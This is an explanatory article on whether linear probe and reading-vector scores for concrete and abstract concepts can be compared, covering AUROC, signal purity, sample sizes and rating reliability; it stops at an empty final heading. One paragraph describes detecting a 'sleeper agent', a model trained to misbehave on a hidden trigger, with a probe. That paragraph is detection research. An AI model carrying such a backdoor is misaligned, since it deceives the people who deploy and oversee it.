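# Can linear probe scores be compared across concepts of different abstraction?

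## What a probe score, a reading vector and an abstract concept are

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to test whether that activity carries information about a concept. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built probes for parts of speech, sentiment, truthfulness, emotion and many other properties of text, and they usually summarize each probe's performance in one score, such as accuracy. Scores can differ greatly between concepts, and a probe for a concrete concept such as "dog" often scores higher than one for an abstract concept such as "justice". Readers tend to conclude that the network represents dogs well and justice badly. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how researchers obtain the scores and what they mean by "abstract".

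### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of usually several thousand numbers for every token. This list is the token's activation at that layer. It is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Probing relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space. If "dog" has a direction, texts about dogs lie further along it than other texts, and a flat boundary can separate the two groups. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the hypothesis into separate claims: that contrasting pairs of examples share a subspace,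 that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector to the activations can change it. A substantial fraction of the papers in the survey assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, without testing any of these claims.

To build a probe for "dog", a researcher proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 (about dogs) or 0 (not about dogs). These positive and negative examples are the stimulus set.
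2. Run every text through the model and save the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Reduce each text to a single vector, since a text of 40 tokens has 40 activations and the classifier takes one. This step is pooling. Common rules are to keep only the last token's activation or to average over all tokens.
4. Train a logistic regression on part of the texts. It computes *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *h* is the pooled activation, *w* holds one weight for each entry of *h*, *b* is an offset, and *p* is the estimated probability that the text is about dogs. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can.
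5. Apply the finished probe to held-out texts, which played no part in training, and compare its output with their labels.

The held-out texts matter because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training texts can usually fit its training labels perfectly, whatever they are. Researchers measure this capacity with control tasks, which use random labels. If the probe also does well on the held-out texts, the concept is decodable from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that decodability is a modest finding, because later layers may never use the information the probe detects.

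*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling, holds the texts, the layer and the way of building a direction fixed and varies only the pooling rule. It covers 17 concepts and 37,693 passages, with 700 training passages per class. The choice of which token to read can also affect accuracy, and the better token can depend on the prompt. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues gave Llama 2 models descriptions of everyday scenarios inside a prompt about the happiness in each scenario, then tried to tell from the activations which of two scenarios was happier. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the last token of the prompt gave 80.4% accuracy and the token for the word "happiness" gave 78.6%. When the researchers added a misleading hint to the prompt, the last token gave 71.7% and the "happiness" token gave 76.9%.

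### Accuracy, AUROC and chance level

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe classifies correctly. Its meaning depends on the mix of classes. If nine texts in ten are not about dogs, a rule that always answers "no" reaches 90% without using the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 and points out that it can't be called high or low without a baseline. A common baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent class, as the rule in the dog example does.

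AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three dog texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-dog texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The dog text has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a dog text and a non-dog text, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With a cut-off at 0.5, the accuracy is 4/6. Adding 0.4 to every score puts all six texts above the cut-off and lowers the accuracy to 3/6, but it doesn't change the order of the texts or the AUROC.

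A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Chance level, the average score from random guessing, is 0.5 whatever the mix of classes, because a random guess ranks the positive example above the negative one half the time. The score from any single test will vary around that average. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, the standard error is about 0.06, so a single result of 0.56 is only weak evidence that a probe does better than chance.

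### Reading vectors

Training a classifier is one way to get a direction for a concept. Another is to use representation engineering, Zou and colleagues' name for a family of methods for reading and changing a model's activations. Their procedure produces a direction called a reading vector.

Zou and colleagues use a prompt template to instruct the model to consider the amount of some concept in a text. The template ends just before the model would state the amount. They insert each text and record the activation of the last token. Then they pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and rescale the differences to a common length. The subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, including the template. It works best on minimal pairs, which differ only in the concept, though they found that random pairs often do well enough. For a behaviour such as honesty, they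 vary the prompt instead, putting the same statement after an instruction to play an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other.

The researchers then apply principal component analysis to the differences to find the directions in which they vary most. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, is the reading vector *v*. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researchers use labels to decide which way it points. To score a new text, they take its activation *h* and compute the dot product *h*·*v*, the projection of the activation on the vector. Typically, 5 to 128 pairs are enough. With vectors built from 50 pairs, Zou and colleagues picked the likelier of two events 92.6% of the time and the riskier of two actions 90.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probability and risk are both abstract, so abstract concepts do not always get low scores.

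A simpler construction is the difference of class means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and co-workers used it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They computed the direction from prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Projections onto this direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and co-workers attributed this to the triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions could separate them. Concepts in ordinary models may not be so widely separated.

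The two constructions can disagree, and the reason is worth a little algebra. Write each difference as *d* = *m* + *e*, where *m* is the difference of the class means and *e* is everything else that happens to differ between the two texts, such as topic or length. Averaging many differences cancels *e* and leaves *m*. Principal component analysis looks for spread, and if every pair has the positive example first, *m* is the same in all of them and adds no spread. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives the extreme case: when all the differences are identical, the first component does not even exist. The cure is to reverse the order of a random half of the pairs, as the formula in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does. Now *m* points forwards in some pairs and backwards in others, and it contributes a variance equal to its squared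 length. If that is much larger than the variance of *e* in any direction, the first component lies close to *m*. If it is smaller, the component may follow topic or length. Zou and colleagues saw something like this in their own experiments on question answering, where a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the sampled texts happened to share a superficial feature. (How much the construction matters also varies by concept, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found for compassion and honesty.)

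Researchers often evaluate a reading vector by correlating its projections with people's ratings of the same texts, such as how strongly each text concerns justice. A correlation of 1 means that projections and ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that a straight-line fit to the projections does not help predict the ratings. For yes-or-no labels, an AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0, because the rank-biserial correlation between score and label equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

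Either result is a near-zero score, which means the researcher found no signal with this direction on these texts. A signal may still exist, because the correlation can be 0 despite a strong relation if that relation is curved, for example when projections are high for both the lowest and the highest ratings. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

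### Three senses of "abstract"

In the study of language, "abstract" most often means low in concreteness, or remote from the senses. Psychologists measure concreteness by asking people to rate words. In the standard English collection, by Brysbaert and co-workers, at least 25 people rated each of about 40,000 words and expressions from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). According to *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, "banana" averaged 5.0 and "glory" 1.45.

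The word can also mean general. "Animal" stands above "dog" in a taxonomy and covers more kinds of thing, yet every animal is as tangible as every dog. The usual yardstick here is WordNet, an electronic dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from "entity" downwards, so that a deeper noun counts as more specific. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared depth-based measures of specificity with the concreteness ratings of 13,518 nouns and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.36. Part of the weakness may lie in WordNet. Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, asked people instead, showing them four words at a time and having them pick the most and the least specific. The correlation with concreteness rose to 0.55. That is substantial, but it leaves about 70% of the variation in concreteness unexplained, and words of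 every combination exist. On scales that run from 0 to 1, Ravelli and colleagues report these values:

| Word | Concreteness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| maggot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| body | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| neurotic | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| knowledge | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Machine-learning researchers also call a representation abstract when it stays the same across changes in wording or context. Zou and colleagues aimed for this with their emotion texts, more than 1,200 short scenarios that contain no keyword giving the emotion away. Anger, for instance, appears as "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway." In *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026), 125 people wrote short definitions of concepts, and a language model's vectors for the definitions still grouped them by concept after the researchers had removed the concept's name. Unlike concreteness and specificity,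 independence from wording is partly a property of the stimulus set, because texts about the same concept, such as anger, can include its keywords or omit them.

Studies mix these senses. *Word Ladders* (2024) notes that research on abstraction often assumes intangible concepts are also general. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) defines abstraction as the complement of concreteness but computes it from depth in WordNet. *Bridging Natural Language Processing and Psycholinguistics* (2023) also uses depth to measure concreteness, so it scores "ambulance" as more concrete than "car", although both are tangible. Ratings have a different weakness, because people usually rate words in isolation, and a word like "field" gets very different ratings once they know whether it means a field of tomatoes or a field of research.

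Comparing probe scores for "dog" and "justice" therefore changes several things at once. "Dog" is concrete, and people also rate it as highly specific (0.82). "Justice" is intangible and also general, since *Beyond concreteness* places the narrower "restorative justice" under it. Texts about dogs nearly always contain the word "dog", while a story about an unfair inheritance may not use the word "justice". Comparing "dog" with "animal" would come much closer to isolating generality.

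### An invented example and its rival explanations

Suppose a researcher trains two logistic-regression probes, one for "dog" and one for "justice", on activations from the same layer of the same model. On held-out texts, the "dog" probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and the "justice" probe reaches 0.58 (both figures are invented). This means that the "dog" probe scores a random text about dogs higher than a random text about something else 97% of the time, while the "justice" probe does the same for texts about justice 58% of the time.

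Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the stimulus set, the model and the model's training data. The researcher in the example kept only the model and its training data fixed, so the difference in scores may come from the probe or the stimulus set. It may also arise because the model's activations separate dog texts from other texts more widely than they separate justice texts.

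The choice of texts alone could produce the gap in scores. If the dog texts are full of leashes and barking and the negative texts are recipes, a classifier that saw only the words would do about as well as the probe. For "justice", the positive and negative texts might both be court reports and family quarrels, which are harder to tell apart by their words.

Wrong labels also pull a probe's score towards 0.5, however good the activations are. People seldom disagree about whether a passage concerns a dog, but they disagree more about abstract concepts, according to earlier work that Durstewitz and Buehler review. If a random fifth of the texts in each labelled class really belong in the other, a probe that ranks every text correctly has a measured AUROC of 0.8. Label errors would have to be far more common than that to bring 0.97 down to 0.58 by themselves, but other causes may also contribute.

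The number of examples matters because a probe has to estimate thousands of weights. A few dozen texts may be enough to find a good boundary when the two classes lie far apart, but if the classes are close together, a boundary found from that many texts may depend mostly on which ones happened to be sampled. The score for "justice" could still be rising with each added text when the researcher runs out of them.

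Finally, the probe and its pooling rule may suit one concept better than the other. One mention of a dog is enough to determine the label, and averaging activations over tokens can preserve that signal. Whether a passage concerns justice may depend on who did what to whom and what they deserved. The activations could represent this in a form that a single linear boundary misses, or at a token the researcher did not read.

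## Theory: what a probe's score depends on besides the model

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, put several of these explanations into one mathematical model. They study demographic bias, using probes that test whether activations carry information about the gender, race, religion or age of the person a text describes. They begin with an auditor who trains a gender probe on minimal pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" and gets an AUROC of 1.0. The same probe on the same language model gets 0.70 on a corpus in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, it gets 0.55, indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li did not study abstract concepts, so applying their results to "justice" is an inference, although the mathematics makes no reference to demographics.

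### Separation

The texts of each class form a cloud of points in activation space. Hai and Li assume that the two clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) and have the same spread, so only their centres differ. The separation *s* is the distance between the centres in units of that spread. It is given by *s*² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the points of one class vary in each direction. The same gap between the means therefore gives a smaller *s* in a direction where the clouds are wide.

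The best linear probe gives every text a score. After rescaling, the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1, the positive texts average *s*/2 and the negative texts average −*s*/2. If we draw one text from each class and subtract the scores, the difference averages *s* and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent scores add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

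AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The formula gives 0.50 at *s* = 0, 0.76 at *s* = 1, 0.92 at *s* = 2 and 0.998 at *s* = 4. Under these assumptions, no other classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better.

Dividing by the spread makes a large difference in practice. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text, then used probes to predict the remainder of each number from 0 to 999 after division by 10 from the network's vector for that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) scored 85, while an LSTM, an older design, scored at chance. The signal that repeats every ten numbers was larger in the LSTM, but the LSTM's vectors also varied far more within each class along the same directions,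 and the classes overlapped. They also prove that this signal can be arbitrarily large even when no linear classifier does more than slightly better than chance.

The formula for AUROC is a textbook result. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) checked it in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* on Llama-3.3-70B and two smaller models. They trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks, then tested each probe on other datasets from the same domain. The probes ranged from useless to good, and most of the measured AUROCs were close to the formula's curve. The Gaussian assumption roughly held. Skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases, and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) was within 1 of zero in 79%.

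The curve is almost flat above *s* = 4, so a score near 1 shows only that the separation is at least about 4. Hai and Li measured a separation of 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B and 39.8 for age in GPT-2 XL, and both probes had an AUROC of 1.000. Probes with equal scores can therefore differ nearly fivefold in separation. Ying and colleagues report separations above 20 on every dataset, which would put newer models in the flat region too, though these estimates may be partly inflated. They estimated each separation from one half of a dataset, and for the 70-billion-parameter model this half had fewer texts than an activation has entries. Hai and Li report such a case, with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and a true separation of zero, in which the simple estimate was 3.24. The estimate fell to 0.50 when they estimated the difference of means separately on two halves of the data and combined the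 results.

### Signal purity

So far, every text has carried evidence of its label. Hai and Li now assume that only a share α of the texts do, and they call α the signal purity. The remaining, neutral texts still have labels, but their activations come from a third cloud midway between the other two, whatever the label.

The best AUROC follows from counting cases. In a random pair of one positive and one negative text, both carry evidence with probability α², and the positive text then wins with probability Φ(*s*/√2), as before. Exactly one of them carries evidence with probability 2α(1 − α). The gap between the average scores is then only *s*/2, so the chance of winning is Φ(*s*/(2√2)). With probability (1 − α)² neither text carries evidence and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding up gives

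AUROC = α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Take a separation of 8, where the first Φ is practically 1 and the second is 0.998. With α = 1 the AUROC is about 1.00. With α = 0.5 it is 0.250 + 0.499 + 0.125, or 0.87, and with α = 0.3 it is 0.090 + 0.419 + 0.245, or 0.75. Two concepts that a model encodes equally well can therefore score 1.00 and 0.75 because of the texts. The formula gives these values for other combinations:

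| Separation | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| *s* = 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| *s* = 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| *s* = 8 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A concept with a smaller separation can even score higher. A concept with a separation of 1 and pure texts scores 0.76, slightly more than a concept with a separation of 8 and a purity of 0.3. Hai and Li prove that no classifier, however flexible, can score above the formula's value when the neutral cloud lies exactly midway.

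Their set-up suits pairs of opposites, such as "man" and "woman", where texts of both classes can carry evidence. A probe for "dog" compares texts about dogs with texts about anything else, and the negative texts have no marker of their own. If the positive texts without evidence look like negative ones, the same counting gives an AUROC of αΦ(*s*/√2) + (1 − α)/2. Low purity then lowers the AUROC more than in their set-up. At a separation of 8, it is 0.75 for α = 0.5 and 0.65 for α = 0.3.

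*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a related argument about probes that predict a quantity. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effects vary from study to study. A probe then predicted the total precision of the studies from the activations, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.64. On new data with noisier measurements, the R² fell to 0.40. Most of this drop occurred because the new data contained less information about the hidden variation, much as a low purity leaves less for a probe to find. The best possible R² from the full input (the ceiling) fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the best R² from the simplest inputs alone (the floor) rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling on the old data and 82% on the new, so its lower R² was not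 a sign that the representation had become worse.

### Curvature and correlated nuisance factors

A linear probe measures distances in a straight line, and this costs something if a model arranges a concept along a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such arrangements in language models, with the days of the week on a cycle and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Two points on a sphere can be far apart along the surface, but the straight line between them is never longer than the diameter, which is 2/√κ for a sphere of curvature κ. Hai and Li derive a cap from this:

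AUROC ≤ Φ(√2/(√κ σ))

where σ is the standard deviation within a class along that straight line. (The cap is approximate, and assumes that each class covers only a small part of the sphere.) If the diameter is twice σ, the AUROC can't exceed 0.92, and if the diameter equals σ, it can't exceed 0.76.

In simulations on spheres with noise in every direction, a nonlinear probe did not recover the difference. Even a detector that knew the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface scored within 0.002 of the linear probe, because the noise had blurred the positions. It is unclear how much curvature matters in real activations. Hai and Li's estimator had a median error of 17% on surfaces of known shape, and they draw only qualitative conclusions from it for language models. A high score also does not show that the representation is flat. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*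 (2026), a study of vision models, points out that a linear probe can also succeed when the concept lies inside a much larger curved structure.

Another cost comes from nuisance factors, which are properties that vary between texts for reasons unrelated to the label. For "justice", formality might be one. Suppose the nuisance factor has its own direction in activation space, at an angle to the concept's direction whose cosine is ρ, and that texts vary along it with standard deviation η, in units of the remaining spread. The best probe tilts away from the nuisance, and its effective separation becomes

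*s*√(1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²))

A probe that points along the concept's direction is left with a lower value, *s*/√(1 + ρ²η²). With *s* = 2, ρ = 0.8 and η = 3, the AUROC would be 0.92 without the nuisance factor, 0.82 for the best probe and 0.71 for the probe along the concept's direction. In this model, the difference of class means points exactly along the concept's direction. A reading vector built from that difference can therefore score well below a trained classifier on the same activations, by an amount that depends on which nuisance factors the concept has.

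Hai and Li also tested this on real activations. They chose training sentences so that the gender label correlated with an irrelevant property, whether the sentence was about a profession or a character trait, and tested on balanced sentences. The AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest setting. Intermediate results were noisy because each came from a single random draw, so the experiment supports an overall loss but not the exact shape of the formula.

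### How many test examples a probe needs

If a probe's scores are independent of the labels, its AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of exactly (*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1)/(12*n*₊*n*₋), where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test texts. This null distribution of AUROC is the same whatever the distribution of the scores, provided there are no ties. For *n* texts split equally between the two classes, the standard deviation is close to 1/√(3*n*).

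A researcher who wants to claim a signal requires the AUROC to exceed 0.5 by *z*₁ of these standard deviations. The choice of *z*₁ fixes how often pure chance passes the test, and 1.645 corresponds to 5% false positives. A second number, *z*₂, fixes the statistical power, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% probability of detecting a signal that is there. The best attainable AUROC must then exceed 0.5 by at least (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√(3*n*). When the signal is weak, its excess over 0.5 is about α*s*/(2√π). Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

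*n* ≈ (2.05(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*s*α))²

At a separation of 1, with 5% false positives and 80% power, this comes to about 26 test texts for α = 1, 290 for α = 0.3 and 2,600 for α = 0.1. A tenfold drop in purity requires a hundred times as many texts. With 300 test texts at a separation of 1 and a purity of 0.1, even the best possible probe would pass the test only about one time in five. Hai and Li recommend calling a failure under such conditions "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". The same distinction matters for published null results.

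The formula is an approximation for weak signals. At *s* = 1, solving the full condition gives slightly higher numbers, about 30, 311 and 2,731. For strong signals, the approximation is very inaccurate. At *s* = 8 and α = 0.1, it gives 41 texts, but the full condition gives about 230. Above a separation of about 6, stronger encoding no longer reduces the number of texts, because the neutral texts limit the score.

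These numbers all assume the best possible probe, but in practice researchers have to train one. In simulations with a known separation, Hai and Li needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity to detect a signal half the time with trained probes. Since *n* grows with the inverse square of α, trained probes need four to six times as many examples at a given purity.

Common practice can also make chance look like a signal. Researchers with few texts often use cross-validation, in which they divide the texts into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every text has a score. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, mostly with 1,000 repetitions per setting, and counted how often it detected a signal when the nominal false-positive rate was 5%. They divided the texts in five different random ways. Treating these as five independent experiments gave a false-positive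 rate of 22% to 37%. Treating them as one experiment lowered it to between 7% and 11% in the valid settings, which was still too high because each text's score comes from a probe that was trained on the labels of other texts. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4 brought the rate below 5%, but required about twice as many texts for the same power. The problem grows with the number of concepts. Without the correction, a set of 24 probes on pure noise produced at least one false detection 83% to 95% of the time.

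Pure noise is also an easy baseline to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the original network with probes on copies whose weights are random. The probes on these copies can score above chance because the activations still depend on the words in the text.

### Tests on language models

Hai and Li tested the purity formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT-base and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the four attributes, they put marker pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "young employee" and "elderly employee", into 340 sentence contexts about professions, traits and activities. This gave 680 marked sentences per attribute, and they made another 680 neutral sentences by using "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. They set the purity by varying the proportion of marked to neutral sentences, and gave the neutral ones random labels. The probes were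 logistic regressions on middle-layer activations averaged over tokens, and no context appeared in both the training and test sets of a split.

At α = 1, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000. At α = 0.3, with 300 sentences, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the formula's maximum of about 0.755. Hai and Li then measured each separation once, at α = 1, and used it to predict the scores at nine purities. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, gender in BERT.

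The agreement is good, but it is a limited test of the formula. Above a separation of 6.6 the predicted curve barely depends on *s*, and every measured separation was above 8, so almost any large value would have fitted as well. Hai and Li also added the neutral sentences and random labels themselves, so some dilution was inevitable. The experiment does show that real activations resemble the Gaussian clouds closely enough for the formula to work, and that probes trained on a few hundred sentences come within a few points of the maximum. Probes seem to come closer to it for concepts with larger separations. At α = 0.3 the measured separations and the AUROCs had a rank correlation of 0.85, although the theoretical maximum was nearly the same for all 24 concepts. The likely reason is that a wide gap is easier to find from few examples, which learning curves could test.

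Scores also depended on the layer. When Hai and Li scanned every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and of BERT at α = 0.3, the best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 points higher than the last one, and the best layer varied with the attribute. A gap of a few points between two concepts at one fixed layer may therefore shrink or reverse at another.

Most of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the sentences came from templates. When another language model paraphrased the sentences, the AUROCs at α = 1 stayed at 0.984 or above, but the separations fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the separation dropped from 8.3 to 2.8. The Gaussian formula predicts an AUROC of 0.977 at a separation of 2.8, close to the measured 0.984. The templates had exaggerated the separation without visibly changing the AUROC. Ying and colleagues' results make the relation between separation and AUROC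 credible for larger models and more natural texts, but these researchers did not vary the purity.

### When abstract concepts would have lower purity

Purity is a property of the texts and their labels, not of the concept. If the concept is central to every text in a stimulus set, α is close to 1 however abstract the concept is. The stimulus set in *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* comes close to this. Its 903 synthetic prompts all mention demographic information, either as an incidental administrative detail or as something subtly relevant to a decision. That distinction is about as abstract as "justice", yet probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 on prompts from a different generator, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that used only the words.

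Lower purity is more likely when labels are assigned to a larger unit than the passage, such as a whole article. Suppose a researcher cuts newspaper articles tagged "justice" into passages of 40 tokens. Many passages will contain only dates, names and procedure, and nobody could tell from them that the article was about justice. Passages from an article about dogs are more likely to mention a dog, a leash or a vet. Short passages have a similar effect even without article tags, since whether an inheritance was unfair may depend on a promise made three pages earlier.

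Counting keywords would exaggerate this difference, because a text can carry evidence of a concept without naming it. In Hai and Li's experiments, a probe trained only on sentences with gender markers also ranked neutral sentences about "a person" with a given profession by the gender stereotype of that profession, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't distort their main results, because the neutral sentences had random labels. But when they made the labels follow the stereotypes part of the time, the score levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 at low purity instead of falling towards 0.5.

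The model also doesn't cover texts that each carry a little evidence. Hai and Li treat a text as either marked or neutral, and leave graded purity to future work. Many texts about abstract concepts are probably in between, and their effect would look more like a small separation than a low purity. A single AUROC can't distinguish the two, since 0.75 fits both a separation of 8 with α = 0.3 and a separation of about 1 with α = 1. The distribution of the probe's scores could distinguish them, because the neutral texts would form a separate cluster at a separation of 8, while all the scores would form one broad hump at a separation of 1.

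The invented probes have AUROCs of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.58 for "justice". If both separations were large, the formula for concepts without an opposite would give purities of 0.94 and 0.16, so only about one "justice" text in six could carry any evidence of justice. That is conceivable for passages cut from tagged articles, but hardly for stories written about justice. The researcher can check by showing people a sample of the positive texts without their labels and counting how many they recognize as being about justice.

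## Measurement theory: when reading-vector correlations are comparable

Correlations between reading-vector projections and people's ratings also differ between concepts. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured them for single words, using the vectors that Gemma 3 models assign to tokens before the first layer. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten pairs of opposites, and projected 301 words onto each direction. The correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A correlation also depends on how noisy the ratings are, how widely they vary and how many items there are, so this range doesn't by itself show that the models represent some scales much better than others.

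### Noise in the ratings and projections

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items and not from noise. Suppose each average rating is a true value plus noise that is unrelated to anything else. The noise does not change how the ratings covary with the projections, on average, but it widens the spread of the ratings. A correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so it shrinks. Noise in the projections has the same effect, which gives the attenuation formula:

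observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of projections)

With perfectly reliable projections, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.57 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.9, and as 0.42 if they have a reliability of 0.5.

Averaging over more raters makes ratings much more reliable. If single raters have a reliability of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* raters a reliability of *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For ρ = 0.3, this is 0.56 with three raters and 0.91 with 24. Kozlowski and colleagues had an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. They mention measurement error but do not correct for it. For rating noise alone to turn equal true correlations into 0.7 and 0.3, the worse scale would need a reliability of 0.18 or less, which with 24 raters means a ρ of about 0.01. Raters would have to show almost no agreement, so rating noise probably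 explains only a small part of the range.

A correction for unreliable ratings also has to use the reliability of the ratings that were correlated. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) tested 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals by size, in GloVe, an older set of word vectors. The median correlation was 0.47, which the paper adjusted to 0.61 by dividing by the correlation between one rater and the average of the others (median 0.76). That adjustment is sensible for comparing the projection with a single person, but the ratings were averages over about 25 people. If single raters agree that well, the average has a reliability of about 0.97, and the attenuation formula would raise the median only to 0.48.

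Projections are noisy too, because a reading vector depends on which examples were used to build it. A researcher can estimate their reliability by building two vectors from separate halves of the examples, projecting the same texts onto both, and correlating the two sets of projections. The Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2 then corrects for building each vector from only half the examples.

Low reliabilities make the correction unstable. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to measures of how well language models put judgements into words. For peer reviews, where reliability was low, one version of the correction gave impossible values above 1 in 42% of resamples. Underestimating reliability also makes the corrected value too large, a problem *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes for short questionnaires. The correction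 hardly changes near-zero scores, since an observed 0.05 becomes only 0.07 at a reliability of 0.5.

The formula removes only random noise. If ratings of kindness partly reflect whether people like the word, a vector for general goodness will also correlate with them. Kozlowski and colleagues found that three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in their 28 sets of projections, and these resembled the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity long known from human ratings. A correlation of 0.6 for "justice" could therefore come largely from a good–bad direction. Researchers can check this by correlating the same projections with ratings of pleasantness.

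### Whether people agree less about abstract concepts

Most of the evidence that people disagree more about abstract concepts concerns what words mean to them. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language*, a consensus paper, reports that participants agree more when they list properties and associations for words like "dog" than for words like "justice". Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 90 words across 20 adults, using ratings and brain activity, and found larger individual differences for more abstract words.

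The effect may be small, though. In a follow-up to Durstewitz and Buehler's study of definitions, Durstewitz measured how similar different people's word associations were for 7,619 concepts. That similarity had a correlation of 0.17 with concreteness, so concreteness accounted for less than 3% of the variance. The brain evidence is also disputed. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend.

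Agreement about concreteness follows a different pattern. *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words* reports the highest agreement for very concrete words, less at the abstract end and the least in the middle. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, also describe strong agreement at the extremes and more disagreement in between. According to *Beyond concreteness*, people reliably rate "justice" as abstract but disagree about "game", which can be a physical activity or something less tangible. The average can hide such a split. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* points out that if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the mean is 3, although nobody thinks the word is in the middle.

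Applying the attenuation formula to a "justice" vector requires a measure of how well raters agree on how strongly each text concerns justice, and none of these studies measured that. Two people can define justice differently and still agree that a story about an unfair inheritance has more to do with it than a recipe does. Ratings of intangible properties can be reliable. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated 80 sentences for valence (how pleasant they are) and coherence, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.86. Averaging the three raters' scores would raise these reliabilities to 0.98 and 0.95, and the remaining difference would change a correlation by about 2%.

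### Restricted range

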